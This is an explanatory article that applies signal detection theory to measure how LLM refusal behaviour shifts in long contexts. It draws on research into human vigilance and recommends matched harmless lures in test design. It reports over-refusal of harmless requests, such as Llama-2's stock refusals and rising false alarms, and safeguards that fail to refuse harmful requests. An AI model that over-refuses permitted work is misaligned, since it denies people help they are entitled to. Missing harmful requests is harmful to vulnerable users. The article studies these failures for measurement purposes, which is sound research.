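# Measuring how safety behavior changes over long contexts with signal detection theory

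## Why a falling refusal rate has more than one explanation

Developers train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to refuse some requests, but that training does not always remain effective in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), writing that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the back-and-forth grows. The statement gave no figures, but it described an example in which ChatGPT at first points someone who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline, then, after many messages over a long period, offers an answer that goes against its safeguards.

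When researchers give figures, they often report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses at a given length of conversation or document. If that rate falls from 95% to 60%, something has gone wrong, but the rate alone doesn't identify the cause. The model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It may tell them apart as well as ever but require more evidence before it refuses. Or it may have overlooked some requests entirely. Psychologists who study people watching for rare signals have debated much the same question for decades, and one of their tools, signal detection theory, can also be applied to refusals.

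### The systems and their terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The window holds the conversation so far, any uploaded documents and the output of any tools the model has used. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, or about 2,500 pages at that page's rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot, so a model that refuses less in a long context may simply be doing everything less well.

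A refusal is a response that declines the request. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, a model follows instructions from users and developers unless the instructions fall into categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion". A safe completion helps as far as safety limits allow, sometimes only in general terms.

Developers who build a product on a model add their own standing rules, usually in a system prompt, a block of text placed before the conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for cases where instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Some hard rules apply to everyone, and below them are defaults that a developer or user can change. When a developer's rule forbids discussing a subject, the model thus has to decide whether to decline a request or go ahead, just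 as it does with a safety rule.

Safety classifiers are separate models that label a prompt or response safe or unsafe so that the provider can block what they flag. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, Claude Fable 5 comes with classifiers that can decline requests, while Claude Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities but a limited release, comes without them. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found in *LongGuard* that classifiers miss more unsafe text as inputs get longer, and that some begin to produce output that programs can't parse.

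Refusals can also become more frequent. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) put filler text around harmful tasks. One model refused more of the tasks and another refused fewer, and the team came to doubt refusal rate as a safety measure. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku's refusal rate on questions with a false premise rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens of context to 89.6% at 128,000. A false premise alone doesn't make a question a safety matter, so a rising refusal rate needs explaining as much as a falling one.

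### Evidence, threshold and four outcomes

Signal detection theory came out of the mathematics and engineering of noisy communication channels in the 1950s, and psychologists adopted it for experiments on the senses. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone walking on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps and sees what may be an outline. These impressions combine into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there, which varies between occasions even when the facts are the same. The evidence is stronger on average when somebody is there, but a quiet person in thick fog can produce weaker evidence than an echo in an empty street.

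A harmful request plays the role of the person in the fog. Each request gives the model some evidence that it should refuse, which can be pictured as a position on a line. Harmful requests lie further to the right on average, but both kinds spread out because some harmful requests are mildly worded and some harmless ones sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The two kinds form overlapping bell-shaped distributions. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount of evidence need not exist as a number at any one place inside the model, although some classifiers come close to having one in the margin by which they favor the label "unsafe" over "safe".

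With two kinds of request and two responses, there are four outcomes. Refusing a harmful request is a hit and complying with it is a miss. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm and complying with it is a correct rejection. The hit and miss rates sum to 1, as do the false-alarm and correct-rejection rates, so the hit rate H (the refusal rate on harmful requests) and the false-alarm rate F (the refusal rate on harmless requests) are enough to determine all four.

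To get from these rates to positions on the line, the theory assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same spread, and takes that spread, one standard deviation, as its unit of length. The function z then turns a proportion into a position: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(95%) is 1.64. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Since 10% of the harmless distribution lies beyond the threshold, the threshold must stand 1.28 units above the harmless mean. Since 95% of the harmful distribution lies beyond it, the harmful mean must stand another 1.64 units further on. The two means are therefore 2.93 units apart (the unrounded figures add up to that), and this distance is the sensitivity, d′:

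d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The position of the threshold needs a point to measure from, and two are in use. One can start at the harmless mean, which gives the 1.28 above:

k = −z(F)

Or one can start at the midpoint between the two means, where a threshold favors neither response. This is the usual criterion, c:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In the example, the midpoint is 1.46 units above the harmless mean. The threshold is slightly below the midpoint, so c is negative (−0.18), which means the model is slightly inclined to refuse. Notation varies between authors. Landy uses c for the quantity called k here, while recent papers on refusals measure c from the midpoint.

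The midpoint is d′/2 above the harmless mean, so the two measures of the threshold are tied together:

c = k − d′/2

Substituting the definitions confirms this, since −z(F) − ½[z(H) − z(F)] equals −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Because c is measured from the midpoint, it can change even when the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a long context makes harmful requests harder to recognize and changes nothing else. The harmful distribution moves left toward the harmless one, and the midpoint moves left half as far. The threshold stays the same distance from the harmless mean, so it is now further to the right of the midpoint, and c rises. A researcher who looks only at c will report that the model has become more reluctant to refuse, when it is actually applying the same standard to weaker evidence.

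An ROC curve shows the same relations graphically by plotting H against F for every possible threshold at one fixed sensitivity. If a model changes its threshold, it moves along its curve, and H and F rise or fall together. If it loses sensitivity, it drops to a lower curve, closer to the diagonal where H equals F and refusals carry no information about harm.

Landy says an observer's threshold should depend on how common signals are and how much harm each kind of error does. Someone who expects few signals should require more evidence before reporting one. A baggage screener who misses a bomb does far more damage than one who opens a harmless suitcase, so screeners should open suitcases readily. Either factor could change over a long context. Thirty harmless requests in a row are some evidence that the thirty-first will be harmless too, and a model that raised its threshold for that reason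 would be following the theory, but it would also be more likely to miss a harmful request.

### One fall in the hit rate, several causes

The same model has H at 95% and F at 10% on short inputs. If H falls to 60% on long inputs, the false-alarm rate on those inputs depends on what caused the fall.

If only the threshold has moved, d′ is still 2.93. A hit rate of 60% puts the threshold 0.25 units below the harmful mean, which is 2.67 units above the harmless mean. Almost no harmless request produces that much evidence, so F should be about 0.4%.

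If the model has lost sensitivity and k is unchanged, F stays at 10% by definition. The harmful mean has fallen to 0.25 units above the threshold, so d′ is 1.53. The criterion c has risen from −0.18 to 0.51, even though the threshold has not moved relative to harmless requests.

The refusal rate can also fall because of lapses, which are trials where the model complies without processing the request. If the model performs as before on all other trials, lapses must make up about 37% of trials to lower the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 60%. Lapses also occur on harmless requests, so F falls in the same proportion, from 10% to about 6.3%. With these rates, d′ is 1.78 and c is 0.64. From these values, the model appears to have become less sensitive and shifted toward compliance, but neither change has occurred on the trials where it processed the request.

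| Cause | H | F | d′ | c | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs, for comparison | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 | 1.28 |
| Threshold shift only | 60% | 0.4% | 2.93 | 1.21 | 2.67 |
| Sensitivity loss, k unchanged | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity loss, c unchanged | 60% | 54% | 0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Lapses that end in compliance | 60% | 6.3% | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.53 |

*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025), a primer for researchers on human vigilance, gives the rule of thumb behind the fourth row: a loss of sensitivity lowers the hit rate and raises the false-alarm rate, whereas a more conservative criterion lowers both. The rule holds when the two distributions move toward the threshold from either side, so that c stays the same. In the example, F would then have to be 54%, and the model could barely tell the two kinds of request apart. "The threshold stayed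 where it was" can therefore mean an F of 10% or of 54%, so anyone predicting the effects of a sensitivity loss has to say which meaning they intend.

For long contexts, it is often more natural to hold k fixed. If padding hides a harmful passage, it reduces the evidence of harm in harmful items but has little effect on harmless ones, which had little such evidence to begin with. Landy makes a related point about experiments that mix strong and weak signals at random. The observer cannot know which strength is coming and so cannot keep a separate threshold for each, which means that one false-alarm rate applies to all strengths. A language model's situation is somewhat different because it may have some indication of how long its context is. According to Anthropic, some Claude models receive a running count of the tokens they have used. A model's threshold could therefore vary with context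 length, and whether it does in a given model has to be measured.

The formulas are also limited in what they can show about the mechanism, because they depend only on where the threshold and the two means lie relative to one another. If a long context made every request, harmful or harmless, look milder by the same amount, H and F would change exactly as if the model had raised its threshold. A "threshold shift" is therefore a pattern in behavior, and does not imply that anything inside the model resembles a decision to be more lenient.

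### Harmless requests as the deciding evidence

All four long-input rows of the table have the same hit rate, 60%, so a test that contains only harmful requests cannot distinguish between them. Adding more harmful requests would make the estimate of the hit rate more precise, but it would not help explain why the refusal rate fell.

The test needs many harmless items, and the model has to refuse some of them at short length. With 200 harmless items, the threshold shift in the example predicts about one false alarm on long inputs, the lapses predict about 13, and the sensitivity loss with k unchanged predicts about 20. It is easy to tell 1 from 20, but harder to tell 13 from 20, since chance alone commonly moves such counts by three or four. If the model had refused only 1% of harmless requests at short length, the three predictions would be roughly zero, one and two refusals out of 200. Skinner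 and Giesbrecht describe this floor effect in the classic experiments on human vigilance, where people raised so few false alarms that a drop could not be detected. The remedy is to include lures, which are harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones.

Lapses are also hard to identify, because two observed rates can determine only two unknowns. An H of 60% and an F of 6.3% could result from lapses alone or from a joint change in d′ and c, and distinguishing these explanations requires extra items or an extra assumption. Lapses can also end in refusal rather than compliance. If the same 37% of trials ended in refusal, H would rise to 97% and F to 43%, and the model would look stricter.

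An experiment with images shows how much refusal rates on harmless requests can change a conclusion. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky. They included the harmless requests because earlier studies had used only harmful ones, which makes a change in sensitivity look the same as a change in threshold. In two of the models tested, the picture cut refusals of harmful requests by about half. The refusal rates below are from the paper, and d′, c and k are calculated from them with the formulas above.

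| Model and input | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.66 |
| Pixtral-12B, text only | 48.2% | 3.6% | 1.75 | 0.92 | 1.80 |
| Pixtral-12B, blank image | 23.8% | 4.2% | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.73 |

LLaVA is close to a textbook threshold shift. Its ability to separate harmful from harmless requests is unchanged, though fairly low, and it refuses far fewer of both. Pixtral refuses harmless requests about as often as before and its k has hardly moved, but it has lost about two fifths of its sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues count both among the models whose threshold the image loosened, which is correct because they define loosening as a rise in c. For Pixtral, though, c rose because d′ fell while k stayed nearly constant, and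 c = k − d′/2. They also report d′ separately, and it fell in 8 of their 22 model settings, so the paper contains the information needed to interpret the result as a loss of sensitivity instead.

OpenAI's account of its later repairs has no equivalent of the harmless column. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that new training and short notes on earlier warning signs improved safe responses in long, high-risk conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company describes this as a better ability to distinguish risky requests from benign ones, which is a claim about sensitivity, but the percentages measure only hits. Its check on harmless use found that people had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the notes. Most ordinary chats are nowhere near the threshold, so a model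 that had merely become readier to refuse could also pass that check. The refusal rate on long conversations that sound worrying but are harmless, such as a novelist's or a nurse's, would settle the matter.

### What the cause means for a repair

The obvious repair for a model that refuses too little is to lower its threshold for refusing until the hit rate is back at 95%. In the example, this fully restores the model if only the threshold had moved, and F returns to 10%. If the model lost sensitivity while k stayed the same, the same repair raises F to 54%, so the model refuses more than half of the harmless requests on long inputs. If the cause is lapses, the repair cannot restore the hit rate. The model does not read 37% of the requests, so even refusing everything it does read yields a hit rate of only 63%. Pixtral is a real example of the second case, a loss of sensitivity. To refuse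 48% of harmful requests again with the image attached, it would have to refuse about 14% of the harmless ones, four times as many as with text alone.

Some repairs act mainly on the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under eight families of system prompt, with refusal as the "yes" response. Average c was 0.30 when the prompt stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 when it stressed direct answers, and the difference had the same direction in every model. Sensitivity changed less and in no consistent direction. Spelling out the rules more clearly made models refuse more without reliably improving how well they distinguished requests they should refuse from those they should answer. Three of the 13 models, the proprietary ones, answered only about 30 requests each. The experiment also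 did not vary context length, so the results suggest what system prompts generally do but don't prove that they do the same at 200,000 tokens. The difference of 0.25 in c is less than a fifth of the 1.39 that a pure threshold shift adds in the example, so a stricter system prompt could be the right kind of repair there and still be far too weak to reverse the shift.

Errors can also need opposite corrections. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that are equally accurate at deciding when to use a tool, though one should use one more often and the other less often.

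OpenAI's statement of August 2025 contains a small example of the problem. Besides the trouble with long conversations, OpenAI says that some content was not blocked when it should have been, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and that it is tuning the thresholds. If the classifier underrates all content by a similar amount, lowering the threshold corrects the error exactly. If it mainly underrates severe content, lowering the threshold catches more of that content but also causes more false alarms, and it would be better to make the classifier judge severity more accurately. The statement gives no false-alarm rate, so an outsider can't tell from it which problem OpenAI had.

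## What research on human sustained attention found

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why airborne radar operators in the British air force were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. People watched a clock-like hand that moved in regular jumps and reported its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more gently after that. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare signals vigilance, and this fall the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the 75 years since, adds that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the fall in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to be especially attentive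 had no effect.

Until the early 1960s, most researchers reported only the share of signals that people detected, which has the same weakness as a refusal rate on harmful requests. They neglected false alarms because they took them for guesses. They reasoned that if someone reported a signal on 5% of the trials without one, a few of that person's hits must also be lucky guesses, which a simple correction could subtract. At a symposium in 1961, Donald Broadbent argued for signal detection theory instead, using an experiment in which he and Margaret Gregory had asked people how confident they were. The ratings were consistent with a moving threshold but not with guessing. Another participant mentioned that practice had raised detections and lowered false alarms, and supposed that this meant a stricter criterion. Broadbent disagreed, explaining that a stricter criterion lowers both rates, so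 practice must have moved the two distributions apart.

### Stricter criterion or weaker sensitivity

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory published experiments that used both sounds and lights as signals. They concluded that people's criterion became stricter during a watch while d′ stayed the same. Klein and Feltmate point out, however, that the hit rate in that study did not fall, so there was no decrement to explain.

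In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. Their observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses. Most conditions produced many false alarms, and d′ fell as the session went on. It also fell in forced-choice tests, where observers must choose between alternatives, so a growing reluctance to say "yes" cannot lower the score.

In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment, in which a light flashed every 3.5 seconds and people had to say each time whether it was brighter than usual and whether they were sure. Again, d′ showed no sign of falling. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might drop only in tasks that need difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor saw sensitivity drop at every level of difficulty they tried. Those levels covered d′ from 1.0 to 3.0, and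 Broadbent and Gregory's tasks fell in the middle of that range.

Jerison and Pickett, also in 1963, were more interested in whether observers were attending to the display at all. Someone who looks away or daydreams for part of a watch makes fewer hits and fewer false alarms. In the formulas, this looks like a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, as in the lapse row of the previous section's table. People computing d′ gave the idea little attention, and a good way to test it didn't appear for almost sixty years.

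### Signal probability, pace and memory

In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun studied how the frequency of signals affects the criterion. They showed people a row of six disks every two seconds, and the signal was a disk slightly larger than the rest. Signals appeared on 2% of trials for some people and on as many as 36% for others. According to Klein and Feltmate, the hit and false alarm rates both rose with the frequency of signals, which means that people demanded less evidence when signals were common. Both rates tended to fall over the session, and the criterion became stricter, more so when signals were rare. Averaged over the frequencies, d′ did not change.

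This suggests that the decrement may occur because people begin a watch expecting more signals than it contains, then adjust as they learn how rare signals are. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported that account. Observers at first reported more signals than occurred, and their number of reports then fell toward the true number. Experimenters can create the wrong expectation, for instance by making signals as common as non-signals in practice but rare in the watch. According to *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, 2017), Craig regarded the whole effect as a by-product of poor training.

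John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence twice. His 1970 review with Kristofferson listed more than ten studies that found no loss of d′ and a smaller group that found one. Many in the smaller group used the clock with the pausing hand. By 1977 he had about 30 more applications of the theory to review. The criterion consistently became stricter over time, which often explained the whole fall in detections and almost always explained part of it. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. In the example from the previous section, a loss of that size takes d′ from 2.93 to 2.34. If k stays the same, the hit rate drops from 95% to about 86%, so this would explain only a quarter of the fall to 60%.

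Raja Parasuraman thought that sorting tasks by pace and by whether the observer has to remember a standard would explain the conflicting results. A "simultaneous" task presents everything needed for the judgment on each trial, while a "successive" task requires the observer to compare each event with a remembered one. He concluded that d′ fell only in successive tasks at a fast pace, and not in all of those. His 1979 experiment tested the idea with sounds presented 15 or 30 times a minute. People listened for a tone inside a burst of noise in the simultaneous version, and for a tone slightly louder than usual in the successive version. Hits and false alarms fell over three 15-minute blocks in all four conditions, but d′ fell only in the fast successive condition.

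Part of that difference may come from how researchers score slow answers. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, gave 57 students a 40-minute task in either a simultaneous or a successive version, with display times adjusted to each person. The decrement differed between the two versions only when the analysis counted late responses as errors. The successive version's demand on memory had not made people's judgments deteriorate faster. A similar artifact could appear in tests of language models if a long context makes the model write more before it reaches a verdict, a length cap cuts the answer off, and the scorer counts it as a miss.

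A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues made losses of sensitivity look much more common. It covered 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 conditions, and found an average effect of 0.71 in the direction of a loss. See and colleagues calculated effects by dividing each change in sensitivity by a measure of the random variation in that experiment, so the 0.71 is not a fall in d′ of that size. A small loss that nearly everyone shows can produce a large effect. The result therefore doesn't contradict Swets's 20%, which describes the size of the loss itself.

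The results contradicted Parasuraman's taxonomy. Fast successive tasks with sensory signals had an average effect of 0.72, but slow simultaneous ones, where he expected no loss of sensitivity, had an average of 0.91, though from only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity declines in many kinds of task, which would mean that researchers had overstated the criterion explanation for twenty years.

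### When false alarms are too rare to fall

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged that conclusion in 2016, citing the floor effect mentioned in the previous section. In many modern vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms even at the start. When their criterion becomes stricter, only the hit rate can drop, so the calculated d′ falls even if sensitivity hasn't changed.

The error can be large. Suppose an observer judges 10 signals and 90 non-signals in each block and has a true d′ of 4.03 throughout. In the first block, the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 0.3%. By the last block, the threshold has risen by 0.76, which lowers the hit rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.02%. The expected number of false alarms is 0.27 in the first block and 0.02 in the last, so most likely neither block will contain any. Because z has no finite value at zero, researchers often add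 half a count to the responses and one to the number of trials, which turns 0 out of 90 into 0.55%. With the same correction to the hits, measured d′ falls from 3.64 to 3.02 while the measured threshold, k, stays at 2.54. The observer appears to have lost a sixth of their sensitivity, although only their threshold has moved.

The same calculation also underestimates the shift in the criterion c, which rises by 0.31, less than half of the true shift. Fraulini and colleagues, who defend the older view, make the general point that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of bias as well as sensitivity, so such rates cannot show that a reported loss of sensitivity was false. They also cannot show that the loss was real.

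Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem by using A′, a measure of sensitivity that supposedly assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity is constant. Since a stricter criterion is the most common result in this field, A′ is a poor choice for detecting changes in sensitivity.

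Thomson and colleagues then designed an experiment to produce more false alarms. Online participants saw a stream of words, one every 1.3 seconds, and responded to any four-legged animal, such as a llama or a squirrel. In the standard version, each of the five blocks of 100 words had 10 four-legged animals and 90 neutral words, such as "apple" and "phone". In the lure version, other animals, such as "canary" and "lobster", replaced 10 of the neutral words in each block. When the team pooled all the non-targets, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more conservative. When they compared targets with lures alone, the conservative shift remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

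Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students. As before, false alarms to lures declined over the session and the criterion became stricter. Sensitivity rose, whether they calculated it from all the words or from the lures. This is evidence against a loss of sensitivity in this task, but adding lures changed the task as well as the measurement, because people who saw them detected fewer of the real targets than people in the standard version.

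Fraulini and colleagues object that neutral words, lures and targets produce three distributions of evidence, with three distances between their means to measure. An observer could also use one threshold to separate neutral words from lures and another to separate lures from targets. They also note that participants still had to sit through 80 neutral words per block, which on their theory could wear down the ability to tell targets from lures. The first objection is sound, but it justifies naming each d′ by the two kinds of item it compares, not leaving lures out. The second is harder to reconcile with the results, because a decline in that ability should have lowered d′ between targets and lures, and neither experiment found a drop.

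### Separating lapses from poor judgment

Lures make changes in the false-alarm rate easier to detect, but a hit rate and a false-alarm rate aren't enough to separate lapses of attention from changes in sensitivity and criterion. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani proposed varying the strength of the signal from trial to trial and plotting the share of "yes" responses against it, which gives a psychometric curve, usually S-shaped. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain that a stricter criterion shifts the curve toward stronger signals, lower sensitivity makes its slope shallower, and lapses lower its top, raise its bottom, or both. Lapses affect the ends because they cause errors even on obvious items, whereas poor judgment causes errors mostly on borderline ones. If a person stops attending on 10% of trials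 and says "no" on all of them, the curve levels off at 90% however strong the signal becomes. If the person says "yes" on half of those trials, the curve runs from 5% to 95%.

McCarley and Yamani's data showed a stricter criterion, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity. Later studies mostly confirmed the criterion shift and the lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) applied the method to existing data from 553 people. An earlier analysis of those data using A′ had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but when the curves were fitted, the change appeared as lapses instead. A preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), also attributed most of the decrement to bias and lapses.

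McCarley, Gyles and colleagues ran the largest test designed for the purpose, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026). They had 356 people judge the distance between two small probes in moving visual noise, 40 times a minute. They chose these conditions because they should encourage a loss of sensitivity. When they compared models, they found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, and against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported such a loss and traced it to a badly specified model.

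Gyles and colleagues used a task closer to a language model's work, because it involved reading symbols. On each trial, 180 online participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether they came from normal network activity, where the numbers averaged 490, or malicious activity, where they averaged 510. Between the first and last four minutes of the 12-minute session, the hit and false alarm rates each changed by about one percentage point. But in the fitted model, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to say "yes" during a lapse. Meanwhile, their estimates of the average became more precise. This gain in precision may have hidden the effect of the lapses, although the changes may also have been too small to show up in the raw rates. A language model's refusal rate could likewise stay flat as the context grows because two changes offset each other.

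Another approach is to require an answer on every trial, so that a missing response no longer counts as "no". Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, asked people to judge whether each image in a stream appeared for a short or long time. Over blocks of about five minutes, "long" responses became rarer for both kinds of image. The criterion rose, and d′ did not change significantly. People also failed to answer more often, but those omissions did not cause the criterion shift.

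Some evidence still supports a real loss of sensitivity. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a large fall in d′ during an 18-minute task without feedback, more than one standard deviation of the differences between people's first and last blocks. The fall was much smaller with regular feedback. But this experiment computed d′ from hit and false-alarm rates, and lapses lower that figure even when judgment on the attended trials hasn't worsened. Studies that model lapses explicitly are a better guide, and on balance they favor a stricter criterion and more lapses as the usual causes of the vigilance decrement. A real loss of sensitivity may still occur in some tasks. Klein and Feltmate call for repeating the task classification by Parasuraman and See's group with methods that can't produce a sensitivity loss as an artifact.

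### What carries over to language models

These measurement problems also apply to models. In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson recommended using signals weak enough to give a d′ between 1 and 2 and keeping false-alarm rates above 2%. Both figures are reasonable starting points for a model. Many models refuse fewer than 2% of ordinary harmless requests, so the test needs lures. Fraulini and colleagues' objection implies that results for lures and ordinary requests should be kept separate.

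They also recommended trying to obtain an ROC curve. Experiments with people do this by collecting confidence ratings. If people answer "sure yes", "unsure yes", "unsure no" or "sure no", each boundary between answers acts as a separate threshold and gives another point on the curve. A safety classifier that outputs a score can be tested at many more thresholds. A chat model that only refuses or complies gives one point, and interpreting it requires assuming that the two distributions are normal and equally wide.

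The test should include some requests so plainly harmful that a model that had read them would almost never comply. Misses on these requests would suggest lapses, as a psychometric curve that levels off below 100% does. The scorer should also record empty or unreadable outputs as a separate category. Chen and colleagues found such outputs from classifiers on long inputs, and counting them as "safe" would repeat the mistake of treating a missing response as a deliberate "no".

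Jerison had a more basic objection to raising the number of false alarms, which he once put to the psychologist Don Norman. Vigilance research began as an attempt to explain watches in which people rarely report anything, and an experiment that provokes more reports may remove what makes such watches difficult. Claypoole and colleagues' experiment, in which lures lowered hit rates, supports his objection. The problem is easier to avoid with a language model than with human observers, who reach each trial having gone through all the earlier ones. An experimenter can give the same long context to many fresh copies of the model and put a different test item at the end of each, so that no copy sees another's lures.

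Researchers have proposed several explanations for the human decrement. Resource theory holds that sustained attention uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the person can restore it. Its supporters cite evidence that blood flow in the brain slows during a watch, and slows more when the task loads memory. Mindlessness theory blames monotony, which makes responding automatic. Resource-control theory says that executive control weakens and lets the mind wander, and opportunity-cost accounts say that people increasingly prefer to think about something else. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory covers the evidence. Some of the causes are plainly biological, since jumping spiders also show a decrement and caffeine reduces it.

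A language model's only equivalent of time on watch is the text it processes. Its weights stay fixed during a conversation, and a pause between messages adds no tokens, so a pause alone cannot tire or rest the model. If its behavior changes late in a conversation, the cause must be the content of the context, its length, or how the model processes text of that length. Mackworth's half-hour break would not affect the model unless someone also shortened or rewrote the context.

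Of the explanations for the human results, expectancy has the most plausible counterpart in models, because a long run of harmless requests is evidence that harmful ones are rare, just as a quiet watch is evidence that signals are rare. In human experiments, this evidence builds up as time passes, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. With a model, an experimenter can fill the same 100,000 tokens with either unrelated prose or hundreds of earlier requests and answers. If only the requests raise the threshold, length is not the cause. That result would show that the model responds to how often harmful requests appear in its context, but not that it forms expectations as people do.

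### "Cognitive fatigue" in transformers

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) borrows the vocabulary of human fatigue. It defines fatigue as a decline that begins while a model is writing, and computes a Fatigue Index between 0 and 1 for each token the model produces. The index has three components. The first, weighted 0.40, is how little the model's final layer draws on the original prompt. The second, weighted 0.35, is entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible next tokens, which counts as a penalty when it is unusually low or high. The third, weighted 0.25, is drift, the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.

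The team studied nine open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and used one of them, OPT-2.7B, for most of the work. OPT-2.7B answered 27,405 questions from three standard sets, writing up to 120 tokens per answer. The index correlated strongly with how much the model repeated itself, at 0.82 to 0.86 across the question sets. The correlation was only about 0.4 over the first 20 tokens alone, so the index gives little early warning.

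The index detects repetitive text well. On one question set, it ranked a badly repetitive answer above another answer 97.6% of the time. Entropy alone did so 95.4% of the time, which is not very surprising because repetitive text tends to have low entropy. Inattention to the prompt, the most heavily weighted component of the index, scored 30.7%, below the 50% expected by chance. The index also rises sharply within the first five tokens. Some of that rise is unavoidable because drift is defined as zero at the end of the prompt and can only increase from there.

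These experiments do not measure vigilance. They contain no rare target for the model to detect and no harmful requests, so they give no hit rate, d′ or criterion. Marwah and colleagues call the term "fatigue" an analogy and warn against using the index as a general indicator of safety. In their most relevant result for long contexts, attention to the prompt was near zero throughout the output when the input was 1,446 tokens long, and substantially higher when it was 192. This fits dilution, in which any one passage takes up a smaller share of a longer context. The low attention was present from the first token the model wrote, so it did not need time to develop.

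They also report a case of what they call "safety fatigue", in which Llama-2-13B-Chat gave stock refusals on question-answering tasks. If the questions were harmless, as such questions usually are, those refusals were false alarms. Either a lower threshold for refusal or lapses that end in refusal would produce them. Distinguishing these causes would require giving the same model harmful requests and clearly harmless ones of varying strength.

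## Designing the test: items, context lengths and scoring

A test that separates sensitivity, criterion and lapses needs harmful requests, lures, several context lengths and a careful scoring rule. Researchers should settle these in roughly the order below, because later analysis can't make up for lures that the model never refuses.

### Matching harmful requests with lures

Each harmful request needs a lure, a harmless request that resembles it in subject, wording, length and format. If the harmful requests concern explosives and the harmless ones concern cooking, a model can get a high d′ just by recognizing the topic. Only some existing test sets include such lures. *Membrane* (2026) notes that AgentHarm, a set of tasks for models that use software tools, includes harmless counterparts. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, does not, so *Membrane* uses counterparts written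 by a language model.

One way to write a pair is to keep the subject and change what the user wants done with it. In examples from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both requests name the same event or institution, but the harmless one asks for a factual explanation and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. The risk is that models may never refuse the explanations. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), a study of how one refusal affects the next request, reports such a result. It started with 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. When these were rewritten as requests to explain the same topic, 263 got an answer on every attempt.

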